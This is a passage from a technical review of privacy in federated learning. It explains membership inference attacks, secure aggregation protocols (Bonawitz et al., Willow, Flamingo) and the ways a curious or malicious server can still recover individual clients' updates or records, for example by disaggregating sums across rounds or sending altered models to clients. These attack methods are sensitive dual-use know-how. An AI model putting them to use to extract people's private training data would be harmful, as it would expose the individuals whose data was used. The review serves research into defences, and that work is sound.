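Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Res-MIA*, attacked only the finished model, a ResNet-18 that ten clients had trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker reduces the resolution of an image in five steps, from 32 by 32 pixels to a single flat colour, and measures how far the model's confidence in its original prediction falls. They expected a larger fall for members, because an overfitted model relies on fine details of its training images.

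The attack had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a simple loss threshold. At a true-positive rate of 80%, its false-positive rate was 19%, half that of the loss threshold. The attack's rate is still far too high to identify individuals when members are rare. Among the 10,000 people in the earlier example, it would flag 80 members and 1,881 non-members, so only 4% of those flagged would be members. The paper gives no result at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

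There are also reasons to doubt the improvement over the loss threshold. The score is the average fall in confidence per step, which equals the total fall divided by five, so only the first and last images affect it. The last image should be the same flat colour whichever enlargement method the attacker uses. Yet the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.72 when Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki switched to a smoother method, which the paper's formula does not explain. A later paper that cites this attack is titled *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (2026).

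### When membership is hard to infer

If a model does about as well on new data as on its training data, its average loss reveals little about membership. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites a 2018 result that uses the gap between training and test performance to put a limit on an attacker's advantage. But a few people can still be at high risk even when the average loss reveals little. If a model memorises 1% of its training records and performs on the rest as it does on new data, the average loss barely changes, yet an attacker may be able to identify that 1% almost with certainty.

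The gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data is also a poor predictor of the attack's accuracy when the attacker can compute gradients. Nasr and colleagues attacked two publicly available CIFAR-100 models, each trained centrally. The ResNet was 16 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data, and the DenseNet was 18 points more accurate. The attack was 64.3% accurate on the ResNet and 74.3% accurate on the DenseNet. Nasr and colleagues attribute this difference to the DenseNet having 15 times as many parameters, which allowed it to memorise more.

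Large cohorts should make membership harder to infer, because each record has less influence on the average. Bai and colleagues tested some of their attacks on the average of a group of clients' models instead of a single client's model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate fell from 12.4% to 1.5% for FedMIA, and from 10.6% to zero for SeqMIA, which follows several measures of a model's behaviour over time. But an attack that tracked only the loss over many rounds did not get weaker. Its true-positive rate was 10.5% on one client's model and 13.3% on the average. Averaging may therefore hide the direction of a client's update better than it hides the lower loss on that client's records. These experiments on combined models, like those by Nasr and colleagues and by Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, involved at most ten clients, whereas a training round on phones involves at least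 50.

Some attacks look successful because the members and non-members in the test differ in ways unrelated to the model. Suppose a hospital trains only on patients with one rare disease, and the non-members in the test have many different diseases. An attacker could then guess membership from the diagnosis without using the model. Nasr and colleagues avoid this problem by defining leakage as what an attacker learns from the model but could not have learned from one trained on other data from the same population.

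Tests with unevenly distributed data may overstate how much the updates reveal, because an image's label can itself be a clue to membership. FedMIA's true-positive rate rose to more than 98% when each client had images from only a few classes. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a client has only one class, the label alone is a strong clue. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, moderately uneven data raised the true-positive rate from 12.6% to 76.0%. Neither paper establishes how much of the increase came from the labels and how much from the updates. A comparison with an attacker who sees only the labels would help separate the two.

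### Defences without a formal guarantee

Differential privacy puts a proven limit on how well any membership test can work, but many other defences have only been tested against known attacks. Bai and colleagues tested six existing defences and a new one, CoFedMID, against seven attacks that follow the models over many rounds. Ten clients trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and either two or five of them used the defence. The table shows the true-positive rate of the strongest attack in each case, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last column shows the change in accuracy from the undefended model's 46%.

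| Defence | Two clients use it | Five clients use it | Change in accuracy with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 12.4% | – |
| Sending only the largest gradient values | 20.1% | 19.2% | −1 point |
| Adding noise to the gradient | 14.7% | 12.5% | −18 points |
| DP-SGD (clipping and noise during training) | 15.6% | 16.9% | −5 points |
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | 16.7% | 14.9% | −6 points |
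| RelaxLoss (keeping the training loss from falling too far) | 14.5% | 16.4% | 0 points |
| HAMP (training for less confident answers) | 21.1% | 15.0% | −10 points |
| CoFedMID | 3.1% | 4.2% | −3 points |

Against each of the six existing defences, at least one attack identified more members than the strongest attack did against undefended clients, although some of the differences are small. Bai and colleagues explain that when only some clients use a defence, their training differs from everyone else's, which makes their records easier to distinguish from other clients' records. A defence can also stop one attack but leave the client open to another. When two clients used DP-SGD, FedMIA's true-positive rate fell from 12.4% to 0.3%, but the loss-tracking attack's rate rose from 10.5% to 15.6%. DP-SGD provides a formal differential privacy guarantee, but with little noise the guarantee can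 be too weak to prevent this.

The existing defences remained unreliable even when all ten clients used them. The SeqMIA attack identified 25.5% of the members under Mixup, 46.8% under DP-SGD and 59.7% under HAMP, and the models lost 14 to 21 points of accuracy. With CoFedMID, it identified 0.6% of the members, and the model lost 4 points.

CoFedMID works mainly by having clients train on each record less often. In each round, the defending clients divide the classes among themselves, and each client trains only on its share, which shrinks as training continues. They bring back some of the excluded records to preserve accuracy, and add noise that cancels out when the server combines their models. With five defending clients, dividing the classes alone cut FedMIA's true-positive rate from 12.4% to 0.1%.

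The noise may offer little protection against a server that knows the design. As Bai and colleagues describe it, each client adds the same random number to all the parameters it wants to hide. The server could probably estimate this number from the average shift in those parameters and subtract it.

Bai and colleagues tested an attacker who knows which clients are cooperating and attacks the average of their models, where the noise has cancelled out. They conclude that CoFedMID withstands this attack, but FedMIA's true-positive rate with five defending clients rose from 0.5% to 5.4%, which is higher than the 1.5% it achieved against an average of undefended models. The researchers assumed that all cooperating clients are honest and did not test attackers who alter their own updates.

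## How does secure aggregation work, and what does it prove?

Many of the attacks that recover or detect individual records need one client's update. Secure aggregation blocks these attacks because the server receives only the sum of a cohort's updates. If an update would show which words a person had typed, the sum shows that somebody in the cohort typed them, but not who. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol that does this on phones, which usually cannot contact one another directly and often lose their connection. The protocol therefore sends every message through the server and still produces a sum when some clients disconnect.

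### Masks that cancel

Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. After applying all its masks, each client sends only the result to the server. When the server adds up the results, the masks cancel and the sum of the original values remains.

Suppose three clients have the values 5, 7 and 2. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 30, clients 1 and 3 share 45, and clients 2 and 3 share 80. All arithmetic is modulo 100, which means adding or subtracting 100 until the result lies between 0 and 99.

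| Client | Value | Masks | Result before the modulo step | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 30 + 45 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 7 | − 30 + 80 | 57 | 57 |
| 3 | 2 | − 45 − 80 | −123 | 77 |

The server adds 80, 57 and 77 to get 214, which is 14 modulo 100. This is the sum of 5, 7 and 2.

The three messages reveal nothing else about the values. If the clients had held 1, 1 and 12, and their masks had been 30, 49 and 86, they would have sent the same messages. Any three values that sum to 14 fit the messages equally well, so even unlimited computing power would not help the server choose between them.

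A real update can have millions of parameters, and each one needs a mask. Exchanging such long masks with every other client would require sending far too much data. Each pair of clients therefore agrees on a short seed, and both expand it into the full mask with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output no practical test can distinguish from random numbers.

The clients also have to agree on the seed without revealing it to the server, which carries their messages, so they use Diffie–Hellman key agreement. In a toy version, everyone works modulo 23 and starts from the public number 5. Client 1 picks the private key 6 and sends 5⁶, which is 8. Client 2 picks 15 and sends 5¹⁵, which is 19. Client 1 then computes 19⁶ and client 2 computes 8¹⁵, and both get 2. The server sees only 8 and 19. With numbers this small it could find the private keys by trial and error, but real systems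 use numbers far too large for that.

### When a client drops out

Suppose client 3 disconnects after agreeing on its masks but before sending its result. The server has 80 and 57, which sum to 37 modulo 100, while the values of clients 1 and 2 sum to 12. The difference of 25 comes from the masks 45 and 80, which client 3's result would have cancelled.

The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for the seeds they had agreed on with client 3, but if one of them dropped out before answering, the server would have to start another recovery. To avoid this, every client splits its private key into shares in advance and gives one to each of the other clients. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it.

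The method is Shamir's secret sharing. For a threshold of two, a client with the secret 40 could choose the line 40 + 3x and hand out the points (1, 43), (2, 46) and (3, 49). Any two points determine the line and therefore its value at x = 0, which is the secret. A single point doesn't narrow down the secret, because some line passes through that point and any possible secret at x = 0. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine.

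After client 3 drops out, the server collects enough shares to rebuild that client's private key and recomputes the masks 45 and 80. It subtracts the leftover 25 from 37 and gets 12.

Recovering masks can expose the value of a client that was merely slow. If client 3's message of 77 arrives after the server has recovered client 3's masks, the server can add 45 and 80 back to get 202, which is 2 modulo 100, the client's value. A malicious server could get the same result by pretending that client 3 had dropped out.

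Bonawitz and colleagues solved this by adding a second mask to each value. Each client draws a private seed, expands it into a mask that no single partner knows, and distributes shares of the seed as well. If the private masks are 11, 60 and 24, the clients send 91, 17 and 1. If all three messages arrive, the server collects shares of the three private seeds, removes the private masks and again gets 14. If client 3 drops out, the server removes the private masks of clients 1 and 2 and the leftover pairwise masks of client 3, and gets 12. If client 3's message then arrives late, the server can remove its pairwise masks to get 26, but the private mask, which the server doesn't know, still hides the value.

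An honest client will give the server a share of another client's key or a share of its private seed, but never both. The full protocol runs as follows:

1. Each client creates two pairs of keys, one for masks and one for encrypting messages to other clients. It sends the public keys to the server, which passes them on.
2. Each client splits its private masking key and its private seed into shares, encrypts them, and sends them to the other clients through the server.
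3. Each client adds all its masks to its update and sends the result.
4. In the malicious version only, each client signs the server's list of the clients whose updates arrived. The server collects the signatures and sends them to everyone.
5. The remaining clients send seed shares for the clients on the list and key shares for those that dropped out. The server removes the masks.

If fewer than t clients remain at any step, the protocol stops and the server gets no sum.

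### What the security proof covers

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that, in the honest-but-curious version, if the server and any group of fewer than t clients pool everything they have seen, they learn nothing about the other clients' updates except the sum. If fewer than t clients send a masked update, the colluding parties do not learn the sum either. Clients who collude without the server learn nothing from the protocol about anyone else's update, although they may receive the new global model afterwards.

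The proof uses a simulator, a program that gets only the colluders' own inputs and the sum of everyone else's. In the first example, a simulator given only the sum of 14 could pick 80 and 57 at random and choose 77 to make the total correct. Bonawitz and colleagues showed that a simulator can produce messages for the whole protocol that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. The colluders could have produced such messages themselves, so the real ones give them no usable information beyond the sum.

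A malicious server can also lie about who has dropped out, and tell different clients different things. The signatures in step 4 prevent this, because honest clients release their shares only after seeing t signatures on the list they signed. To get two different lists accepted, the server would need 2t signatures. Honest clients sign one list each, but colluding clients can sign both. With n clients, of whom c collude, the server can get at most n + c signatures. The protocol is therefore secure if

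2t > n + c

With 100 clients and 33 colluders, for example, a threshold of 67 is enough, since the server would need 134 signatures and could get only 133. Any sum the server learns then includes inputs from at least 67 − 33 = 34 honest clients. The protocol can still finish if 33 clients drop out. If no clients collude with the server, a threshold of 51 is enough.

The two versions rest on different assumptions:

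| | Honest-but-curious version | Malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| Clients colluding with the server | Fewer than t | Few enough that 2t > n + c |
| Key agreement | The standard Diffie–Hellman assumption | A stronger variant of it |
| Clients' identities | No outside check | A trusted registry of public keys, or a server that is honest when it passes on the keys |
| Hash functions | No idealisation | The proof treats a hash function as perfectly random |

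Both versions also require a secure pseudorandom generator and secure encryption. Without the registry, a malicious server could invent every other client the victim thinks it is dealing with. It would then receive all the victim's shares and could remove the masks.

Neither proof guarantees that the server gets a correct sum, or any sum. A malicious client can send faulty shares or malformed messages that cause other clients to quit. Bonawitz and colleagues left identifying such clients and recovering from the damage to future work.

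### Why clients round their updates

Model parameters are usually fractions, but masking uses whole numbers from a fixed range. Within that range, a client can choose a random mask that makes every masked result equally likely, whatever the original value. No distribution gives all real numbers equal probability, so adding a random fraction would reveal some information about the original value. Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds fractions, which could prevent large masks from cancelling exactly.

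Clients therefore scale their updates and round them. The system in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), for instance, multiplies each value by a power of two before rounding. With a factor of 1,024, a change of 0.0137 becomes 14.03, which rounds to 14. The server then divides the final sum by 1,024. A larger factor loses less precision but takes more bits to send.

The range also has to be large enough to hold the sum. If each of the three clients in the example had the value 40, the sum would be 120, but the server would get 20 instead. With 1,024 clients and 16-bit values, the sum can need 26 bits, so each client has to send 26 bits per parameter.

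FedAvg weights clients by the size of their datasets, and the server can compute this weighted average from plain sums. Each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and appends that number as an extra entry. The server then divides the summed updates by the summed counts, without learning how much data any one client has.

### What the protocol costs

With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit parameters, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from the extra bits needed to hold the sum, and the rest from keys and shares. With 16,384 clients and the same model size, the factor rises to 3.62 because every client exchanges keys and shares with every other. With 16,384 clients and about 16.8 million parameters, it is 1.98 because the keys and shares are small compared with the update.

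Dropouts are expensive for the server. Bonawitz and colleagues measured these server computing times for updates with 100,000 values:

| Clients that drop out | 500 clients | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| 10% | 62 seconds | 181 seconds |
| 30% | 143 seconds | 414 seconds |

If nobody drops out, the server has to regenerate only one private mask per client. If 300 of 1,000 clients drop out, it also has to regenerate the masks between each of those 300 and each of the 700 remaining clients, 210,000 in all. In tests of the honest-but-curious version on a single processor thread, without network delays, a client's computing time was 0.8 seconds with 500 clients and 1.7 seconds with 1,000, and dropouts hardly affected it. In a test across distant data centres, a run with 1,000 clients and almost no dropouts took 28 seconds.

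### Fewer partners per client

*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for every client to exchange masks and shares with every other client. Each client exchanges them only with a set of neighbours, whose number grows with the logarithm of the cohort's size. In the honest-but-curious version, a billion clients can take part with the same computation and communication per client that the 2017 protocol needed for a thousand.

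Having too few neighbours would put clients' privacy at risk. If all of a client's neighbours colluded with the server, they could reveal all its pairwise masks, and the server could get the private mask in the normal way and unmask the client's update. If the network of neighbours split into separate groups, the masks would cancel within each group, and the server could learn each group's sum. Random selection makes both unlikely. If 5% of clients collude, the probability that 20 randomly chosen neighbours all do is about 1 in 10²⁶. But the neighbours also hold the client's shares, so the number of colluders among them must stay below the threshold for rebuilding a secret, which requires more neighbours. With 10,000 clients, of whom up to 5% collude and 5% drop out, each client communicates with 3% of the others. Its update is then virtually certain to be summed with at least 5,000 others.

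Secure aggregation does not guarantee that a malicious server learns only a single total for the whole cohort. Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Flamingo* that with 5,000 clients, 20% of them colluding and 20% dropping out, the server can learn separate sums for two groups.

Clients have to repeat the setup in every training round, because reusing masks could expose their updates. Suppose client 3 drops out in round 1, so the server recovers its pairwise masks. If client 3 takes part in round 2 with the same masks, the server can obtain its private mask as usual, remove all the masks, and see client 3's update. In the version designed to protect against a malicious server, the clients therefore need either newly registered keys for each round or a server that is honest during every setup.

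Flamingo, a system by Ma and colleagues, needs only one setup for all of training. Each pair of clients shares a long-term secret and derives a new seed from it for every round. A client sends its masked update and the encrypted seeds in a single message, and a small committee of other clients helps the server remove the masks. Training a model on handwritten characters took about 40 minutes with Flamingo and roughly 3.5 hours with the protocol by Bell and colleagues. But Flamingo still needs a key registry for all clients, and it has to determine in advance who takes part in each round.

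### Homomorphic encryption and Willow

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add encrypted updates without decrypting them. Clients then don't need masks or partners, but whoever holds the decryption key could read every update. Threshold schemes address this by splitting the key among several parties, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. Bonawitz and colleagues rejected such schemes in 2017 because they were slow or needed a trusted party to set up the keys.

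*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) identifies further drawbacks. Encrypted updates are larger than the originals, and the key holders have to process more data for larger models. A malicious server could also ask them to decrypt one client's update instead of the sum.

Willow, which appeared at a cryptography conference in 2025, removed the need for clients to wait for one another. Phones check in when they are idle, and at ten phones per second it takes over 15 minutes to gather 10,000. By then, some of the first may have gone. Pairwise masks make this wait unavoidable, because clients need to know their partners before they can mask anything. In Willow, each client sends one message whenever it is ready. It encrypts its update x with its own short key k:

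c = a · k + p · e + x

Here a is public and e is a small random error, without which the server could solve for k. The number p is larger than any possible sum of the updates. A client can encrypt a long update with the same short key by using a different a for each part. Adding up all the encrypted updates gives

Σc = a · Σk + p · Σe + Σx

The server needs only the sum of the keys to remove the first term. It then divides what is left by p and keeps the remainder, which is the sum of the updates. For example, if p is 100, the errors sum to 4, and the updates sum to 14, then the server is left with 414 and the remainder is 14.

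Each client also encrypts its key with a committee's public key, using a homomorphic scheme that lets the server add the encrypted keys. The committee decrypts only the total, which gives the server the sum of the keys. The committee's work does not depend on the size of the model. The committee could consist of phones or a few servers, and Bell-Clark and colleagues assumed 100 members in their tests. A majority of the members must be honest and not collude with the server.

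A colluding client could attack this system by waiting until only one other client has yet to report. It would then add up the earlier clients' encrypted keys and submit the negative of that sum as its own key. The earlier keys would cancel, and the committee would decrypt the last client's key. To prevent this, Willow requires each client to submit a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the client knows its key without revealing it. In the version for malicious servers, a group of verifiers also checks that the sum includes each contribution only once.

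These proofs account for most of the overhead. For an update with 100,000 values, a client uploads just under 500 kilobytes and takes up to 1.8 seconds to create the proof. The server takes about 0.4 seconds per client to check it, more than 100 times as much computing as Flamingo needs per client, but it can check the proofs in parallel as they arrive. Bell-Clark and colleagues estimated that summing updates from a million clients would cost less than 50 cents in rented computing time.

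Willow's clients need no key registry, but without one, a malicious server can more easily add its own clients. It can also leave out honest clients.

*WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in Willow's security proof. To rule out the attack with cancelling keys, the clients' zero-knowledge proofs need a stronger property than the original proof required. WillowFold closes this gap and also reduces the committee's work, which in Willow grows in proportion to the number of clients. With 8 million clients, the committee checks a proof of less than 60 kilobytes in under a second. *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the communication between server and committee constant regardless of the number of clients.

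According to Daly and colleagues, Google deployed both the 2017 protocol and Willow in its earlier federated learning system and combined them with noise for differential privacy. Its newer system relies on trusted execution environments instead.

### Checking updates that nobody can see

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server cannot spot bad ones. If client 3 in the example submits 50 instead of 2, the server gets 62 and cannot tell whether anything is wrong or which client is responsible. A client could use this to sabotage the model or to train it to respond to a hidden pattern. As *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) explains, secure aggregation protects only confidentiality, so checking the updates requires another mechanism.

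One option is for clients to use zero-knowledge proofs to show that their values are within the permitted range. Bonawitz and colleagues considered this, but in 2017 a single such proof would have required more resources than the entire protocol. More efficient methods now exist. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, each client scales its update to a standard length and commits to the values, which fixes them without revealing them. It then proves that no value is too large and that the update's length is close to the standard, since rounding prevents an exact match.

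Such a proof limits how far one client can move the model, but an update of normal length can still move it in a harmful direction. Stronger defences compare the updates with one another. Krum, for example, selects the update closest to most of the others, while the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter. The server cannot apply either rule if it sees only the sum of the updates.

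*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to encrypted updates using several servers, at least one of which must be honest. Comparing and sorting encrypted numbers is very slow, so each client multiplies its encrypted update by a secret random factor, which is the same for all clients and is itself encrypted. The servers compute with these disguised updates and jointly decrypt only the results. If the distances between updates are 4, 9 and 25 and the factor is 7, the servers get 28, 63 and 175. The order is unchanged, so they can select updates without the true distances. The method was up to 10 times as fast as ELSA, an earlier system with two servers, and up to 100 times as fast as another system, Prio. However, a common factor also preserves ratios, so the servers can calculate that the second distance is 2.25 times the first, which they could not do from a sum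 alone.

### What the sum can still reveal

The security theorem for the 2017 protocol does not limit what the sum reveals. When client 3 drops out in the example, the server learns that the other two values sum to 12. If client 1 colludes with the server, they can subtract its 5 and find that client 2 had 7. This does not violate the theorem, which guarantees only that they learn nothing beyond the sum of the honest clients' values, because client 2 is the only honest client left. The theorem also does not protect against the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, because that attack recovers other clients' sentences from the average gradient.

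## Where does secure aggregation stop protecting?

Secure aggregation lets the server see only sums of client updates, so a client's privacy depends on how well the other updates in each sum hide its own. An honest-but-curious server can search a single sum for traces of one update, or compare sums from many rounds. A malicious server can also choose the model and the participating clients so that the other updates hide very little. Most of these attacks don't break the cryptography, because the server still receives only sums.

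### How well other updates hide one update

The sum the server receives is one client's update plus the total of everyone else's, which the server doesn't know. A 2024 analysis treated this total as random noise and examined how reliably the server, given the sum and two candidate updates, could tell which one the client had sent.

Suppose an update has one parameter, the candidates are 5 and 7, and the other clients' total has a standard deviation of 10. The candidates are 0.2 standard deviations apart, so the server picks the wrong one about 46% of the time, little better than guessing. Now suppose the update has 10,000 parameters, the candidates differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each, and the noise is independent across parameters. Each parameter adds a little evidence, and the total distance grows with the square root of their number. It reaches 0.2 × √10,000 = 20 standard deviations,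 so the server practically never picks the wrong candidate.

More clients means more noise, but the standard deviation only doubles when the number of clients quadruples. For d parameters and n other clients, the analysis estimates that the two most distinguishable updates are at least this many standard deviations apart:

Δ ≥ 2 · √(d/n)

To see why, suppose that no update is longer than r√d, where r is the typical size of a parameter's change in the longest updates. Two opposite updates of that length are 2r√d apart. The sum of the other n updates has an average variance of at most nr² per direction, so its standard deviation is at most r√n in at least one direction. If the two candidates lie along that direction, they are at least 2√(d/n) standard deviations apart.

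The table applies this estimate to several models and cohorts. The error rate is calculated assuming that the noise is normally distributed and that the server is equally likely to confuse the candidates either way.

| Parameters | Other clients | Distance is at least | Server's error rate is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 89 | 3.1 | 6% |
| 10 million | 6,500 | 78 | Practically 0 |
| 10 million | 1 million | 6.3 | 0.08% |
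| 10 million | 40 million | 1 | 31% |

A model with 10 million parameters would need about 40 million other clients to bring the distance down to 1, and even then the server could be right 69% of the time. Training rounds on phones usually have at most a few thousand clients. Aggregating the model in small pieces would not help, because the server could combine the evidence from all of them.

The figures for large models are extrapolations, because the theorem used to justify the normal distribution assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the number of clients grows, and real rounds have far more parameters than clients. The two candidates are also extreme, since a client's data will rarely produce an update of maximum length exactly in the direction where everyone else's updates vary least.

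The researchers therefore also tested updates from actual training. They divided about 30,000 census records among 100 clients, which trained a network with 210 parameters for one pass over their data. The server received one sum from 60, 70 or 90 clients. It had estimated how updates vary from 25,000 simulated ones, and the two candidates were the most distinguishable pair among 5,000 simulated updates. Both error rates were as low as 0.5% at the same time, which corresponds to a distance of about 5.2. The formula's minimum for 60 clients is 3.8. Increasing the number of clients in the sum from 60 to 90 made little difference, and the error rates were even lower for a network with 7,850 parameters that classified handwritten digits.

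The server's task in this experiment was much easier than finding an unknown record. It knew both candidates in full, one of them had to be correct, and the researchers had picked a pair that was easy to tell apart. A server that wants to know whether a hospital trained on a certain patient's record usually doesn't know the hospital's other records, so it cannot compute either candidate. It would have to distinguish the updates the hospital might have sent with that record from those it might have sent without it, and one record may change the update only slightly. The experiment is good evidence that summing does not reliably hide an update, but it doesn't estimate how often a server could detect a single record.

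### Average leakage and the worst case

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, reached a more reassuring result by measuring something else. They used mutual information, which is the number of bits that the sum provides, on average, about one client's contribution. For one round of FedSGD with N clients and batches of B records, they proved that

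leakage ≤ (d\*/2) · log(N/(N − 1)) + C · d\*/((N − 1) · B)

Here d\* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters, and C depends on how the gradients are distributed. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. If d\* is 1,000, the first term is about 7.2 bits with 100 clients and 0.7 bits with 1,000 clients.

The bound for a whole training run grows in proportion to the number of rounds a client takes part in. Selecting fewer clients per round does not change the total much. If the server selects a tenth of the clients each round, each client takes part in a tenth as many rounds, but the bound for each one is about ten times as high.

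Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage in experiments. With more than 20 clients and batches of 32 images, less than 5% of the information in a batch leaked for CIFAR-10 photographs, and less than 2% for handwritten digits. They estimate that a CIFAR-10 image contains 1,403 bits, so 5% of a batch is about 2,200 bits, more than one complete image contains. The same percentage could therefore mean a little information about all 32 images or a full copy of one.

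An average can also hide rare but complete leaks. If one dataset in 1,000 leaked entirely and the others not at all, the average leakage would be only 0.1%. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) points out that mutual information therefore does not guarantee privacy in the worst case.

Elkordy and colleagues describe a case in which secure aggregation exposes part of one client's update. If three clients' updates are zero for the same parameters and a fourth client's is not, the sum contains the fourth client's exact values for those parameters. Adding more clients with zeros there would not hide them. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice, and their theorem assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, but real users' data varies more than that. In a language model with a separate input embedding matrix, if only one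 client has used a token, that token's row in the summed gradient comes from that client alone.

The bound is compatible with the 2024 experiment because it limits the average leakage, under assumptions about the gradients, whereas the experiment was a search for the pair of updates that the sum hides least well. The bound is also hard to apply to a real system, because C depends on a distribution that nobody knows exactly and the assumptions exclude networks with ReLU.

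Some projects rely on tests instead. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for analysing biological pathways, combines secure aggregation with experiments to find settings that appear safe enough. These experiments can show safety only against the attacks tested. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) tests the final result separately for membership inference, because hiding each institution's messages does not limit what the result reveals about a donor.

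### Separating sums from different rounds

A server that runs many rounds collects many sums, usually from different combinations of clients. In the example used to explain secure aggregation, three clients had the values 5, 7 and 2. Suppose these values stay the same, but only two clients take part in each round:

| Round | Clients | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 7 |

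The server has three equations with three unknowns. Adding the sums from rounds 1 and 3 and subtracting the sum from round 2 gives 10, which is twice client 1's value, and the server can then work out the other two values. Secure aggregation worked correctly in every round, but its proof covers each sum separately, not what the server can deduce by combining them.

Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, applied this idea to model updates. They write all the sums as a matrix equation,

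G = P · U

where each row of G is the sum from one round, each row of U is one client's update, and P records who took part, with a 1 for every client present and a 0 for every client absent. If the server knows P and has enough different combinations, it can solve for U. It needs at least as many rounds as there are clients, and it cannot separate two clients that always take part together.

In practice, a client's updates vary between rounds because the global model changes and the client trains on different batches. Lam and colleagues therefore assume that the server can keep the global model fixed over many rounds. They treat the remaining variation as noise and recover each client's average update, which the server can then attack as if secure aggregation had not been used. This departs from normal training, and clients could notice that they keep receiving the same model.

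In the 2017 protocol, the server can identify who took part because it relays the clients' messages. Lam and colleagues showed how a server could also work this out from ordinary device statistics. These might show, for example, that a phone trained three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10. Many participation patterns fit those counts, but few also fit the summed updates. They report recovering the complete participation record for up to thousands of clients, although their scaling tests used random numbers in place of real updates.

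### Inferring one client's traits

Reconstructing a whole update requires solving the equations for every parameter, and the errors add up. A server testing for a specific property can avoid this by reducing each sum to a single number before separating the clients' contributions, as Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) do in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*.

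The server first trains a detector on similar data of its own. The detector computes a weighted sum of an update's entries, with weights chosen so that the score tends to be higher if the client trained on a particular record. Because the score is a weighted sum, the score of several updates added together is the sum of their scores. If clients with the record score about 1 and the others about 0, a combined score of 2 for ten clients suggests that two of them have the record. To try to identify which two, the server looks for the set of clients that best fits the combined scores from all the rounds. Unlike the attack by Lam and colleagues, this one works while the global model changes normally.

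In the experiments, 50 clients trained small image classifiers for 300 rounds, with ten randomly selected clients in each round. Five of the 50 had the target image. Kerkouche and colleagues measured the attack's success with the F1 score, which combines the share of those five clients that the attack found with the share of flagged clients that had the image. Finding four of the five and wrongly flagging one other client would give 80%. The attack's score peaked at 79% and 86% in two of the settings they describe.

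The method took about 100 rounds, twice the number of clients, to reach a stable result. Accuracy fell when clients had more data, because one image then had less influence on the update, and when there were more clients in total. The method could also identify clients that were sabotaging the model, which is normally difficult under secure aggregation.

The test favored the attacker. The server had 5,000 or 6,000 images similar to the clients' own. Each client took part in about 60 rounds and used all its data every time, so the target image affected every update from a client that had it. One in ten clients had the image, whereas a real server might be looking for one client among thousands.

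Who takes part, and how often, matters as much as the size of the cohort. The risk is greatest when a moderate number of clients take part repeatedly in changing combinations, because the server can compare the sums from different rounds. A phone that joins a single round contributes to only one sum. If the same hospitals all take part in every round, the server cannot single out one hospital by comparing rounds, because the combination never changes.

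A fixed group is also exposed when its membership changes. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how an attacker could test the combined model for a particular record before and after a company leaves. If signs of the record disappear, the record probably belonged to that company. The project combined secure aggregation with legal controls and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

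Clients cannot detect an attack that only analyses sums, because the server follows the protocol.

### Sending everyone an altered model

A malicious server can make the summed updates reveal more by changing the model's parameters so that each neuron in one layer responds to few records, ideally only one. If a neuron responds to only one record, its gradient reveals that record, or the features of it that reach the layer. The other records in the sum don't contribute to that neuron's gradient, so it makes no difference whether they come from the same client or from other clients.

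Boenisch and colleagues introduced an early attack of this kind in 2021. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that, with 1,000 neurons, it recovered about half of a batch of 100 records. Their own method, which subtracts each recovered record and searches again, does much better when the server can also adjust the parameters. In one test it recovered 98% of a batch of 300 without outside data. With one batch of similar data to guide the adjustment, it recovered complete batches of up to 512 smartphone sensor records.

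The attack targeted a single client's gradient, but the batch of 300 could equally be the combined data of ten FedSGD clients with 30 records each. Secure aggregation therefore makes this type of attack harder by enlarging the batch but does not rule it out. It would still hide which client each record came from, unless the record itself identified its owner.

### Sending different models to different clients

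A server can isolate a target client more directly by sending it a different model from everyone else's. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese described this attack in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021). In principle, the server gives the other clients a model in which part of the network never responds to their data. Their gradients for that part are zero, so the sum for that part equals the target's gradient.

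For example, if the target's gradient for one parameter is 0.5 and 999 other clients send zero, the sum is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 if another thousand clients send zero. The paper reports that the server can recover individual updates perfectly regardless of the number of clients, and the server also knows whose update it has recovered.

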